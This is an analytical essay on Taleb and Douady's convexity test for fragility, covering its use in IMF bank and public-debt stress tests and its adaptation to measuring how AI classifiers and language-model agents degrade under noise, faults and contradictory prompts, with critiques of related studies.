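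### Choosing the outcome, the midpoint and the step

H depends on which outcome the test is applied to. When the spread of the delivery robot's arrival times falls or rises by 20%, its average lateness changes by the same amount in either direction, so H is zero. The tail shortfall, which counts only trips more than ten minutes late, falls from 1.4 minutes to 1.12 or rises to 2.76, so its H is +0.54 minutes. Taleb and Douady distinguish between a bias in the average and a missed fragility in the tail, and they consider the test somewhat more effective when applied to the shortfall. But they regard the simpler version, which uses the average, as good enough to reveal hidden risks, especially with wide steps.

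The choice of midpoint matters most for outcomes that have a ceiling, such as error rates. If a classifier's error rate climbs from 1% to 50% to 99% over two steps of noise, H is zero because the midpoint is at the centre of an S-shaped curve. At a noisier midpoint, where the error rates might be 80%, 95% and 99%, H is −5.5 points. The classifier does benefit slightly from variation there, but only because its error rate is already close to the ceiling.

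Financial regulators often choose extreme midpoints. *Are stress tests still worth the stress?* (Aikman, 2026) points out that the Bank of England's 2021 scenario began with a fall in global growth of roughly seven standard deviations. Three measurements around such a midpoint would show how banks respond to extreme shocks of slightly different sizes, but not how they respond to an ordinary recession.

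Repeating the test with a wider step gives information about the shape of the curve. For a smooth curve and a small step,

H ≈ ½ × f″(m) × Δ²,

where f″ is the second derivative. Doubling the step therefore quadruples H if the bend is steady. If the curve consists of two straight lines that meet at the midpoint, doubling the step only doubles H. An H that grows more than fourfold indicates that the curve bends more sharply further out, so an analyst who stopped after the narrow step would underestimate the fragility.

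The test has no rule for when to stop widening the step. Taleb and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between stressors and outcomes may be almost limitlessly complex, and warn testers against pretending to know it completely. They also don't say how large H must be to count as significant. They suggest dividing H by a natural yardstick, such as a bank's total capital, and using the result to rank similar institutions.

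### Twelve American banks

Taleb and colleagues applied the test to 12 large US banks, identified only by number. A bank stress test simulates a severe economic scenario and calculates how much capital each bank would have left. They measured capital by the Tier 1 ratio, a bank's core loss-absorbing capital as a percentage of its risk-weighted assets. Capital is a payoff, so a negative H signals fragility in this study.

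The central scenario assumed almost no economic growth from 2012 to 2016, leaving cumulative growth 10 percentage points below the IMF's baseline forecast. Such a slump had a probability of about 4%, judging by advanced countries' experience from 1980 to 2010. The scenario also included a lasting 20% fall in house prices and heavy trading losses in the first two years. Statistical models estimated how slower growth would affect credit losses, lending and income. Taleb and colleagues then raised and lowered cumulative growth by 1.5 percentage points (one mean deviation) from the central scenario, and repeated the exercise with changes of 3 points.

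Bank 1 ended the central scenario with a Tier 1 ratio of 1.639%, compared with 0.373% under weaker growth and 2.835% under stronger growth. The weaker- and stronger-growth ratios average 1.604%, so H is −0.035 percentage points. That is small next to the moves of about 1.2 points in each direction, so Bank 1's response to growth is almost linear. Bank 3's response is much less linear. One step of weaker growth lowers its capital ratio by 1.86 points, while one step of stronger growth raises it by only 1.28, giving an H of about −0.29.

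The wider step changes the assessment of some banks. Bank 1's H grows fourfold to −0.141, as it would if the curvature were constant, but Bank 4's grows twelvefold, from −0.019 to −0.230. With the narrow step alone, Bank 4 would have looked almost insensitive to variation in growth. A few banks, such as Bank 11, had a positive H for growth. Taleb and colleagues attribute this to shrinking balance sheets, since credit losses also reduce the assets against which a bank must hold capital.

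The study also changed three drivers of bank capital at the same time: credit growth, credit losses and income before loan losses. The table compares rankings by the ordinary stress test and by the resulting H for the five banks whose change in rank Taleb and colleagues highlight. Rank 1 is the worst in both.

| Bank | Fall in Tier 1 ratio in the ordinary test (points) | Rank by fall | H for the three drivers together, two steps (points) | Rank by H |
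|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.48 | 7 | −6.64 | 2 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 9 | −3.36 | 4 |
| 6 | 15.07 | 2 | −0.69 | 10 |
| 7 | 1.61 | 10 | −3.14 | 5 |
| 12 | 7.63 | 8 | −3.76 | 3 |

Bank 6 looks very vulnerable in the ordinary test but not by H, while the reverse is true of Banks 3, 4, 7 and 12. Bank 7 loses only 1.61 points of capital in the central scenario. It loses another 9.95 points if all three drivers turn out two steps worse, but gains only 3.67 if they turn out two steps better. A supervisor who sees only the central result has no warning that a somewhat harsher scenario could ruin the bank.

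Across all 12 banks, the rank correlation between the ordinary test and H is only about 0.25 when growth is the stressor and 0.15 when the three drivers move together (1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none), although Taleb and colleagues describe the rankings as generally consistent, with several exceptions. The two rankings by H have a correlation of 0.87 with each other. H therefore adds something that the ordinary test lacks, but the study does not compare either ranking with what later happened to the banks, so it cannot show whether the addition is useful.

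A low H does not make Bank 6 safe either. It still loses 15 points of capital, and the low H means only that a moderate error in the three drivers would hardly change that loss. The combined test also leaves out trading income. When trading income is the stressor, Bank 6 has the most negative H of the twelve banks, −0.72 at two steps, about five times the next bank's.

Taleb and colleagues built some of the curvature into the model. They assumed that a bank's funding costs rise faster as its capital runs low, and they included a loop in which banks short of capital cut lending and slow the economy further. Both assumptions are realistic, but they make it unsurprising that the banks with the least capital left often responded most unevenly. The paper notes that curvature in a stress test's output may reflect a true nonlinearity or a model that needs refinement.

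### Several stressors at once

Testing one stressor at a time can miss most of the fragility. The table shows Bank 2's results at one step, in points of capital.

| Driver | One step worse | One step better | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit growth | −1.71 | +1.53 | −0.090 |
| Credit losses | −2.45 | +2.26 | −0.097 |
| Income | −4.51 | +3.93 | −0.291 |
| Sum of the three separate results | −8.67 | +7.72 | −0.478 |
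| All three moved together | −10.24 | +6.17 | −2.035 |

The combined H is more than four times the sum of the separate H values. Bank 2 loses about 1.6 points more than the separate results suggest when all the drivers move in the bad direction, and gains about 1.6 points less when they all move in the good direction. The combined H is more negative than the sum for all 12 banks. For Bank 11, credit losses and income show no fragility when tested separately, and credit growth gives an H of only −0.049, but the three together give −0.212.

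The extra curvature comes from interaction, which means that one stressor changes the effect of another. For two stressors x and y and small steps,

H(both) ≈ H(x) + H(y) + f_xy × Δx × Δy,

where f_xy measures how much the effect of x changes per unit of y. Testing x and y separately never reveals the last term.

For example, suppose 4% of a lender's borrowers default and the lender loses half of each defaulted loan, so it loses 2% of what it lent. If only the default rate varies, between 2% and 6%, the loss varies between 1% and 3%, and H is zero. H is also zero if only the loss on each defaulted loan varies, between 25% and 75%. But if both vary together, the lender loses 0.5% in the good case and 4.5% in the bad case. The average is 2.5%, so H is +0.5 points, and the combined response is convex even though the response to each variable alone is linear.

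If the two stressors moved in opposite directions, the lender would lose 1.5% in both cases, and H would be −0.5 points. The sign of the combined H therefore depends on which conditions get worse together. With three stressors and fixed steps, an analyst could move them along four different lines, and with ten there are 512. The IMF study tested only the line on which all three drivers worsen at once, which is reasonable for banks in a recession. For an AI system, the analyst may not know whether, for example, longer prompts tend to come with more contradictions or fewer. Choosing the line requires some knowledge of the shift, but the test was supposed to work without that knowledge.

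### Public debt

Taleb and colleagues also applied H to the public debt of seven unnamed advanced economies. In the central scenario, annual growth from 2012 to 2016 was two percentage points below forecast. The step was one mean deviation of each country's growth since 1981. Because the outcome is debt, a positive H signals fragility. H was positive for all seven countries, ranging from 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points of GDP for a one-step change and from 1.1 to 8.5 for a two-step change.

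Much of this result follows from arithmetic, because the model multiplies each year's debt ratio by (1 + i)/(1 + g), where i is the interest rate and g is growth, and this fraction is convex in g. Both IMF applications also base their steps on historical variation, despite Taleb's claim that measuring fragility requires no history, so the ranking of countries reflects past volatility as well as curvature. H grows roughly with the square of the step, so a country whose past growth was twice as volatile gets an H about four times as high, even if its debt responds to growth in exactly the same way.

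### When a wrong model gives the right sign

All these figures come from simulations, which may be wrong. Taleb and colleagues argue that H is still informative, and compare the model to an inaccurate tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but still shows whether the child is growing. This comparison is too generous, because growth is the difference between two readings, while H compares two differences. H is therefore closer to a test of whether the child is growing faster than last year. A tape with unevenly spaced marks would still show that the child had grown, but it could easily show the wrong change in growth rate.

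The paper gives three conditions under which the test should correctly show whether harm accelerates. The distributions of losses must have a single peak, the model's error must have the same sign throughout (always too high or always too low), and higher differences, which describe how the bend changes, must not have opposite signs. The paper does not prove that these conditions are sufficient.

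We can check this by adding errors to a known curve. The H of a model equals the true H plus the H of the model's error. The table shows what three imperfect noise simulators would give for classifier A.

| Source of the error rates | One step less noise | Reference noise | One step more noise | H (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 9% | 10% | 19% | +4 |
| Simulator that is always 3 points too low | 6% | 7% | 16% | +4 |
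| Simulator that halves every rate | 4.5% | 5% | 9.5% | +2 |
| Simulator that misses the damage at high noise | 8% | 9% | 9% | −0.5 |

A constant error leaves H unchanged, and a proportional error changes its size but not its sign. This is useful because many models are wrong in roughly these ways. But the last simulator's error rates are too low at every noise level, so it satisfies the condition on bias and still gives the wrong sign.

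The condition on higher differences excludes such a case only if it requires the model and the truth to bend in the same direction, which assumes what the analyst wants to find out. If it requires only that each curve keep bending in one direction as the step widens, it does not exclude the last simulator, whose curve may bend consistently the wrong way. Taleb and Douady list three related conditions for their tail sensitivity and consider any one of them typically enough, while the IMF paper lists its conditions jointly. The sign is least reliable when the model leaves out a mechanism that operates only under high stress, and such mechanisms are a common source of fragility.

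### The claim to outperform other measures

Taleb and Douady write that their test outperforms all other commonly used measures of risk, including stress testing, value-at-risk and expected shortfall. Value-at-risk at the 5% level is the loss that a bank exceeds only 5% of the time, and expected shortfall is the average loss in that worst 5% of cases.

Their best argument, made in the IMF paper, is that if a regulator looks only at value-at-risk at the 5% level, traders have an incentive to take on risks with a probability of 4%. Suppose a trade earns 1 million dollars in 96% of cases and loses 100 million in the other 4%. Value-at-risk at the 5% level shows no loss, but a small step beyond that level reveals the danger. Expected shortfall would also reveal it, since the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is about 80 million. The weakness of expected shortfall is that the analyst has to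 estimate the probabilities of rare losses, often from data that contain hardly any. H avoids this by using a model to estimate what would happen under stress, so it depends on the model instead.

Taleb and Douady offer no comparison on data to support the broader claim. They dismiss value-at-risk and expected shortfall as needing no further discussion, and their evidence against stress tests is the bank Dexia, which got into financial distress shortly after passing one. They do not calculate H for Dexia, so the example shows that a stress test failed but not that H would have succeeded. The abstract in a record of the paper's 2013 version is milder, claiming only that the method "improves on stress testing". The IMF paper presents H only as a supplement to ordinary stress tests.

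The word "outperforms" also presupposes that the measures have the same purpose. Value-at-risk and expected shortfall estimate how large losses are, while H estimates how quickly they accelerate. A bank that would lose half its capital in every scenario has an H of zero. In his reply to a critic in *Nature*, Taleb insists that the relation between fragility and convexity is mathematical, not empirical. That is true of Jensen's inequality, but whether a high H before a crisis identifies the banks that later get into trouble is an empirical question. To answer it, researchers would have to calculate H for many banks in advance and check whether it predicted their losses better than the ordinary stress test did.

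Little follow-up appears to have been published. IDEAS, an online index of economics research, lists 18 works that cite the IMF paper, including Taleb and Douady's own. Their subjects range from bank regulation to energy megaprojects and a South African egg supply chain, and none of the titles mentions comparing H with later losses. The IMF included the paper in a 2020 book on stress testing, which indicates continuing interest in the method but does not show that it predicts anything.

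*Back testing European stress tests* (2017) found that its tests predicted banks' realised losses well, with no bias across bank sizes or ownership types. This contradicts Taleb and Douady's claim that ordinary stress tests have "never worked in history". But the paper also found signs that the tests understated exposures in the countries whose banking systems were most fragile beforehand. H would not correct that error. If a test records only half of a bank's bad loans, and losses are proportional to the loans recorded, it also shows only half of the curvature, so the bank ranks as sturdier than it is.

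## Running the test on a learned model

The bank results came from a simulation, but a developer can stress an AI system directly and record its losses. This avoids simulation error but introduces sampling error, because each loss is an average over a limited number of test items. The developer also has to decide what to vary, what to hold fixed and what to count as harm.

### Stressors and matched items

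The tester must be able to raise and lower a stressor by known amounts without changing the right answer. Examples include noise, blur or brightness for an image classifier; the number of irrelevant passages in the prompt for a language model; and the share of failed tool calls for an agent (a language model that acts through software tools). *Alpha* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, uses out-of-date sensor readings, a weaker grip, unreachable targets and corrupted command syntax.

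The three levels must also be equally spaced, which is easy to get wrong. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tests agents on tasks such as booking flights, and defines fault levels of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, at which 0%, 5–10% and 15–20% of tool calls fail. Between the midpoints of these ranges, the steps are 7.5 and 10 percentage points, so an agent whose losses rose in exact proportion to the fault rate would still have a positive H. The paper's scale for reworded instructions is harder to interpret because it adds up weights assigned to different kinds of edit. Reordering the user's constraints belongs to level 0.2 in the paper's definition but to level 0.1 in its experiments. A count, such as the number of irrelevant sentences, avoids this problem.

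Many stressors cannot go below zero. For example, a tester cannot remove contradictory passages from a clean prompt, because it has none. The midpoint must therefore be at least one step above zero, as in a test using prompts with zero, two and four contradictory passages. The resulting H applies to prompts with about two contradictory passages, not to clean ones.

Each test item should appear at all three levels with nothing else changed. Otherwise, an unusually hard batch of items at the highest level would look like accelerating harm. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) built matched tasks for agents by removing, adding or falsifying information in one input at a time. A second language model checked that the goal was unchanged and that the task still had a solution. Without this check, stress may make the task impossible, and the curvature would then come from the task rather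 than the agent. *Alpha* separates the effects of task and agent by putting a simple scripted controller through the same faults as the language model. If both drop the object at the same grip strength, a better model would not help.

### Measuring average harm and tail harm

The loss should reflect the harm done. Gupta checks the final state of the system, such as whether a reservation is confirmed in the right passenger's name. This is more objective than having another model judge the result, but an agent that books nothing gets the same score as one that buys a ticket for the wrong person. A graded loss would penalize the second mistake more.

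De la Chica and colleagues use an automatic judge, which scores four qualities of an answer from 0 to 1. The judge marks down answers that ignore contradictions or out-of-date information. A model can make these mistakes only if the prompt contains such material, so some of the measured curvature may come from the scoring rules. Having people score a sample of answers at each level would help show whether it does.

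The tester should also calculate H for the tail, such as the mean of the worst 5% of losses, because an average or a median can hide rare, severe outcomes. For one model that Xu and colleagues examined, altered inputs raised the mean computing cost of a successful task by 73% but hardly changed the median, because a few runs were very expensive.

The mean of the worst 5% always covers the same share of cases, so it cannot fall just because mild failures join the tail. Like tail sensitivity, it requires a graded loss. If every error counts as 1, the worst 5% of classifier A's results are all errors at each noise level, so their mean loss stays at 1 and the tail H is zero.

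### How many items the test needs

Suppose the tester uses n separate items at each level. The variance of an average is the variance of a single loss divided by n. The two outer averages each have a weight of one half in H, so their variances count for a quarter:

SE(H) = √[(¼v₋ + v₀ + ¼v₊) / n],

where SE is the standard error and v₋, v₀ and v₊ are the variances of a single loss one step below the midpoint, at the midpoint and one step above it. For losses of 0 or 1, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the error rate.

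Classifier A's error rates of 9%, 10% and 19% give variances of 0.082, 0.090 and 0.154, so the sum in the round brackets is 0.149. With 1,000 items per level, the standard error is √0.000149, or 1.2 percentage points. A's H is 4 points, more than three times the standard error, so the test should detect it.

Detecting a smaller H requires far more data. It takes about 6,000 items per level to reduce the standard error to half a point, so that an H of 1 point equals two standard errors. Even then, an experiment would miss a true H of 1 about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. The sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives about 11,700 items per level for an 80% chance of detection. Agent benchmarks are often much smaller. Xu and colleagues used 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. With 25 items per level,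 A's standard error would be 7.7 points, almost twice its H.

Using the same items at every level can reduce these numbers. For each item, the tester calculates

d = (loss one step below + loss one step above) / 2 − loss at the midpoint.

H is the average of d, and its standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by √n. Items that the model gets right at every level, or wrong at every level, have a d of zero. Suppose that whenever A misclassifies an image at one noise level, it also misclassifies it at higher levels. Then A misclassifies 9% of images only at the highest level, and these have a d of +½. It misclassifies another 1% only at the two higher levels, and these have a d of −½. With 1,000 images, the standard error falls from 1.2 points to 0.48. If the spread of d stayed the same, an H of 1 point would equal two standard errors with about 940 images instead of 6,000 per level.

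Reusing the images is not enough to achieve this for A, which has the same chance of misclassifying every image. Its errors depend on the random noise, so if the tester draws new noise at each level, the three results for an image are unrelated and pairing them doesn't help. The tester should draw one noise pattern per image and scale it to each level.

Agents need a similar arrangement. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) injects tool failures on a schedule that a tester can replay. To vary the fault rate, the tester can draw a number between 0 and 1 for each tool call and make the call fail if the number is below the rate. Reusing the same numbers at a higher rate keeps all the earlier faults and adds new ones. The match is imperfect because an agent may make different calls after a fault.

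Language models add another source of noise because they can answer the same prompt differently each time. Averaging K answers per item divides this part of the variance by K but doesn't reduce the variance from differences between items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the benefit for comparisons between two models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The standard error of the difference was about 6 points when the models answered separate questions, 4 when they answered the same questions, and 1 to 2 when their answers to the same questions were also averaged. The gain may differ when comparing stress levels for a single model. Miller advises against reducing the randomness of the model's answers to save compute, because this changes the behaviour under test.

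Variants of one prompt are not independent. De la Chica and colleagues made ten stressed versions of each of 50 prompts, and treating these as 500 independent prompts could make the results look too precise. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles the problem by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases.

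To estimate the standard error for the tail, the tester again resamples the items with replacement many times, recalculates H for the worst 5% each time, and takes the standard deviation of the results. The tail mean is noisier than the average because it depends on only 50 of 1,000 items. If losses follow an exponential distribution, for example, the standard error of the tail mean is about six times that of the average. But the tail mean is also about four times the average, so if stress scales all losses by the same factor, detecting the curvature in the tail takes about 2.4 times as many items. If stress affects only the tail, the curvature may be easier to detect in the tail mean than in the average.

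A result close to zero also needs an error bar. With 1,000 separate images per level, B's H of zero has a margin of 2.3 points either way (two standard errors), so B could still be moderately fragile. If the images B misclassifies at one noise level also stay misclassified at higher levels, using the same images at every level narrows the margin to 0.6 points.

### Curvature depends on the units

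As with earthquake damage, the sign of H can depend on the units used to measure stress. Suppose a classifier's loss equals the square of the noise amplitude. At amplitudes of 1, 2 and 3, the losses are 1, 4 and 9, so H is +1. An engineer might instead measure the noise by its power, the square of the amplitude. At powers of 2, 4 and 6, the losses are 2, 4 and 6, so H is zero. Both tests use the same classifier and the same physical condition at the midpoint. If the loss were proportional to amplitude, H would be zero on the amplitude scale and negative on the power scale.

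Let u = g(x) convert a stressor x into new units, and suppose that both g and the loss f rise with x. The loss is convex in the new units only where

f″/f′ > g″/g′,

which means that the loss must bend more sharply, relative to its slope, than the conversion does. Linear conversions, such as Celsius to Fahrenheit, have no bend and cannot affect the sign. But any steadily rising loss becomes a straight line if we use the loss itself as the unit of stress, so no response is convex in all units.

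The scale used to measure the outcome matters too. Suppose a clinic's staff can find and correct up to 100 errors per 1,000 images for €10 each, and every further error costs €200. The table shows H for the two classifiers on three scales. The log-odds of an error, a common scale in statistics, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of errors to correct answers.

| Outcome | H for classifier A | H for classifier B |
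|---|---|---|
| Error rate | +4 points | 0 |
| Log-odds of an error | +0.32 | −0.02 |
| Cost per 1,000 images | +€8,950 | +€1,900 |

A is fragile to noise on every scale, but B is neutral by error rate, slightly antifragile by log-odds and fragile by cost. The transfer theorem of Taleb and Douady has the same problem, because its nonlinear function may only express the same outcome on a different scale.

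The choice of units can change which loss looks larger. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, altered inputs lowered average scores by 15.3 points on a benchmark of professional work and by 6.6 points on a benchmark of software tools. Relative to the original scores, the loss was larger on the software tools benchmark, at 26.4% compared with 21.8%.

One reply is to use physical units. This works fairly well for the share of tool calls that fail, but it doesn't settle the choice between amplitude and power, which are both physical, and text has no standard unit of difficulty. If a tester adds 0, 10 or 20 contradictory passages to a prompt with ten sound ones, the count rises in equal steps, but the contradictory share goes from 0% to 50% to 67%.

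Another reply is to base the steps on observed variation. Taleb and colleagues used the mean deviation of past growth, which sets the size of the step but leaves the choice of unit open. Using percentiles settles both. Suppose the noise in a clinic's records has an amplitude of 1 at the 10th percentile, 2 at the median and 5 at the 90th percentile. These are the same three conditions whether the clinic records amplitude or power, so the losses and H are the same too. The steps are no longer equal, though, and this affects H. If the loss equals the amplitude, H is +1 because the noise rises further above its median than it falls below it, even though the loss rises in a straight line with amplitude. The choice of percentiles remains arbitrary, and the method relies on past records, which may not cover the shift that occurs.

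A better remedy for the outcome scale is to set losses by the harm that errors cause. An average loss is informative about total harm only if the losses can be added up. Amounts of harm can be added, and so can errors if they are all equally bad, but log-odds do not measure harm. This approach leaves open whose harm counts and how much weight to give an injury or a wrongful refusal. The result also applies to only one use of the model, since B would not be fragile by this measure at a clinic with enough staff to correct every error.

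Using percentiles and consequences ties H to observed conditions and actual harm. This helps in deciding whether to deploy a model in a particular place, but fragility still depends on more than the model. Testers should therefore publish the three losses as well as H, so that others can apply their own estimates of harm.

### Saturation

The table shows how H changes as a hypothetical classifier's error rate approaches its ceiling. The error rate follows a standard S-shaped curve, and the step is one unit of noise.

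| Noise at the midpoint | One step less | Midpoint | One step more | H (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 11.9% | +2.1 |
| 4 | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | +4.1 |
| 5 | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 0 |
| 6 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | −4.1 |
| 8 | 88.1% | 95.3% | 98.2% | −2.1 |

Near the ceiling, H is negative even though the classifier is usually wrong there. On a curve that is flat at both ends, the upward and downward bends cancel exactly, so averaging H over the whole range of noise would hide the fragility.

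The ceiling also affects the check with a wider step. At a midpoint of 4, doubling the step raises H from 4.1 to 12.0 points, a threefold increase, whereas constant curvature would produce a fourfold one. The increase is smaller because the upper measurement has reached 73% and has little room left to rise, but the tester might wrongly conclude that the danger grows slowly with larger shocks.

Taleb and Douady class S-shaped payoffs as robust, which makes sense when the worst outcome is limited, as with a bet of a fixed amount. But harm can keep growing after the error rate reaches its ceiling, because the errors themselves may become more serious. A graded loss can measure that increase. The tester should also choose a midpoint within the conditions of present use, where the system still works acceptably, and report the loss at that midpoint alongside H.

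### Several stressors at once

As in the bank study, the tester has to move stressors together as well as one at a time. When nobody knows which conditions will worsen together, the tester can choose combinations at random. For each stressor, a coin toss decides whether it moves up or down on one side of the midpoint, and the other side reverses every move. With sᵢ = +1 or −1 for the direction of stressor i and small steps,

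H(s) ≈ Σ Hᵢ + Σ cᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ,

where Hᵢ is the separate curvature of each stressor, cᵢⱼ is the interaction between two stressors, and the second sum runs over all pairs.

Each product sᵢsⱼ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the interactions cancel on average. The average H over random directions is therefore the sum of the separate values, and the interactions show up in how much H varies between directions. Suppose ten stressors have no curvature individually, but one pair has an interaction of 4 points. The average H is zero, but H is +4 in half of the directions and −4 in the other half. Six random directions would include at least one harmful direction 98% of the time.

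Random directions are less reliable for finding failures that need many conditions at once. If harm appears only when five particular stressors all worsen, one direction in 16 includes that combination, and forty random directions would all miss it about 8% of the time. The problem is much worse if the tester treats each pixel of an image as a separate stressor. If a classifier's loss curves in only one of 10,000 independent directions, a random direction captures on average a ten-thousandth of that curvature. It is therefore better to test a few meaningful stressors, such as blur and brightness, than thousands of raw inputs.

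De la Chica and colleagues fit a single response surface to many combinations of stress levels. The squared terms measure the curvature in the response to each stressor, and the product terms measure interactions between stressors. Their model has 17 coefficients for four stressors, while a full quadratic model for ten would need 66. A smooth surface also tends to blur sudden thresholds, so the tester should run the three-point test directly in any direction that appears dangerous on the fitted surface.

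Searching for the worst direction also biases its estimate upward. If a tester tries 100 directions in which the true H is zero, and each estimate has an independent standard error of half a point, the highest estimate will be about +1.25 points by chance. Retesting that direction on new items removes this bias.

### A short protocol

1. Before testing, write down the stressors, the loss and the smallest H that would affect the decision to deploy.
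2. Set the midpoint and the outer levels from records of actual use. Without records, use a natural count with equal steps and check whether the sign of H survives another reasonable unit.
3. Prepare each item at all three levels, reuse the same random noise or fault schedule, and confirm that the task still has a solution at the highest level.
4. Run a pilot with about 100 independent items and calculate the standard deviation of d. For H to equal two standard errors, the full test needs (2 × standard deviation / smallest important H)² items, and about twice as many for an 80% chance of detection.
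5. Report the three losses and H, with standard errors, for both the average and the worst 5%.
6. Repeat with wider steps until the highest loss approaches its ceiling.
7. Move all the stressors in the harmful direction together, then try random combinations, and retest the worst one on new items.

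## What tests of neural networks and language-model agents have found

Two studies apply antifragility to learned systems. One removes parameters from image classifiers, and the other gives language-model agents difficult prompts. Neither calculates H, and both use the word "antifragile", or a variant of it, for systems that get worse under stress. Other studies of language models had different aims but published losses at three or more levels of a stressor, enough to calculate H.

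### Removing parameters from image classifiers

A neural network's parameters are the numbers it learns in training. Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023), in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, set more and more of them to zero and measured the effect on accuracy. They tested four networks on three sets of images, ranging from handwritten digits to photographs. Their main filter removes every parameter below a threshold, which rises in 25 steps until none are left. The score is

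average over all thresholds of (share of accuracy kept − share of parameters kept).

A negative score means the parameters are fragile, a score near zero means they are robust, and a positive score means they are antifragile. The comparison assumes that a network without spare parameters would lose accuracy in proportion to the parameters removed.

A network can therefore count as antifragile while it gets worse. Suppose a network keeps 90% of its accuracy after losing half its parameters, and none after losing all of them. At the halfway point, it is 40 percentage points above the baseline, which raises its antifragility score under Pravin and colleagues' measure. For Taleb and Douady's test, the shares of accuracy lost are 0% at the start, 10% at the halfway point and 100% at the end. H is the average of the first and last losses minus the middle one, or 50 − 10 = +40 points, which indicates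 fragility because nearly all the harm comes in the second half.

The two measures do not always disagree. Pravin and colleagues found that some layers (the successive stages of a network) could lose all their parameters with only a slight fall in accuracy. They trace this to batch normalization, which rescales a layer's output using statistics stored during training. If accuracy fell linearly from 100% to 90% of its original level as parameters were removed from such a layer, the score would be positive and H would be zero, and calling the layer "antifragile" would mean little more than that it is redundant.

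The first convolutional layer, which processes the raw image, and the last layer, which produces the classification, were fragile in every network and on every set of images tested. Some scores changed during training. ShuffleNet's parameters, for example, went from fragile to antifragile on one set of photographs.

Pravin and colleagues then compared these results with those on images altered by an attack that shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. They used the difference to decide which layers to keep training, and froze the fragile ones. This made the networks more accurate under the same attack, especially on photographs. However, the paper's formula and its explanation give the difference opposite signs, which makes it hard to tell which layers count as fragile. The study also used only one attack, which was fairly simple.

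*Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied the same scores to networks that choose actions, using total reward in place of accuracy, and reported similar patterns. This kind of test is useful for engineers who want to shrink a network, but it is less informative about distribution shift, which changes a network's inputs and not its parameters.

### Banking prompts under stress

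De la Chica and colleagues tested language-model agents with a framework they call CAFE (Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation). The 50 original prompts are requests to assess a bank's risks, and the 500 stressed versions mix the four stressors (contradiction, excessive detail, ambiguity and out-of-date information) at random levels. One version adds a note that a bank's capital is both comfortably above target and below the level that triggers a recovery plan. It also includes unaudited ratios and reports from earlier years.

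Five architectures, or ways of organising calls to a language model, answered the prompts:

- The flat architecture makes a single call.
- The hierarchical one has four specialists, whose reports a fifth call combines.
- In the debate, an optimist and a pessimist argue before an arbitrator.
- The meta-adaptive one starts with a debate and adds a controller that can demand a stricter synthesis.
- The ensemble has three independent analysts and a fourth call that builds a consensus.

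The automatic judge scored coherence, well-grounded new inferences, handling of contradictions and preservation of structure. The average score was between 0.81 and 0.84 on the original prompts and between 0.54 and 0.57 on the stressed ones. More elaborate organisation did not help, as the flat architecture lost the least quality and had the highest average under stress.

The rest of the method does not use this fall in quality directly. It has three steps:

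1. For each architecture, fit a response model that predicts the four scores from the four stress levels.
2. For each answer, search for the stress levels that best explain its scores. The search minimises the squared difference between the actual and predicted scores, plus 0.05 times the squared distance from the stress levels actually built into the prompt. De la Chica and colleagues call the result the observed stress.
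3. Add up the variances of the four observed stress levels, and subtract the same sum for the designed levels. The result is the Jensen gap.

The gap is named after Jensen's inequality because a variance is the average of a square minus the square of the average. De la Chica and colleagues call a gap above 0.01 "antifragility-compatible" and one below −0.01 fragile. They argue that when observed stress varies widely, it reveals differences between situations that a future system could learn from.

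| Architecture | Fall in quality | Jensen gap | Typical error of the response model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 31.8% | 0.079 | 0.104 |
| Hierarchical | 32.8% | 0.087 | 0.116 |
| Debate | 33.7% | 0.078 | 0.113 |
| Meta-adaptive | 32.6% | 0.081 | 0.115 |
| Ensemble | 35.4% | 0.098 | 0.129 |

All five gaps are positive, and their 95% intervals lie well above 0.01. The ensemble has the largest gap, and its quality currently falls the most under stress. De la Chica and colleagues conclude that it still offers the greatest opportunity for learning.

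### Why the gap does not measure accelerating harm

H compares the harm from a rise in stress with the relief from an equal fall. The Jensen gap compares the spread of two sets of stress levels, and one of those sets is an estimate. De la Chica and colleagues say they do not calculate the gap from task quality, but readers who know Taleb's use of Jensen's inequality could easily assume they do.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that an architecture's scores drop from perfect to worthless as stress rises, and drop faster at higher stress, exactly as the response model predicts. The search in the second step then returns the designed stress levels, because they fit the scores perfectly. The gap is zero, so CAFE would classify the architecture as resilient, even though its quality collapses at an accelerating rate.

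The study collected the data needed to measure acceleration. If a stressor's squared term in the response model has coefficient α for some score, the corresponding loss has H = −αΔ² for steps of Δ either side of the centre. A negative α would therefore signal fragility. The paper does not report these coefficients.

### How unexplained variation can produce a positive gap

The response model explains just under half of the variation in the scores, with an average R² between 0.45 and 0.49. R² is highest for preservation of structure (0.67 to 0.72) and lowest for the handling of contradictions (0.24 to 0.35). The judge is deterministic and always gives the same answer the same score, so the unexplained variation must come from other sources, such as differences between the banks in the prompts or the wording of the answers.

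The second step turns this variation into apparent stress. Take one stressor with a standard deviation of 0.2 and one score that drops by 0.5 as stress goes from 0 to 1. Let other influences move the score by 0.1 in a typical case, so that R² is 0.5. If an answer scores e below the prediction, the search raises the observed stress by

0.5e / (0.5² + 0.05) = 1.67e.

An answer that scores 0.1 too low therefore makes its prompt appear to contain 0.17 more stress than it did. These adjustments have a variance of 0.028, which raises the total variance from 0.040 to 0.068. With four such stressors, each with its own score, the gap would be 0.11, larger than any gap in the study. This example does not require the architecture to have reacted to stress in an interesting way.

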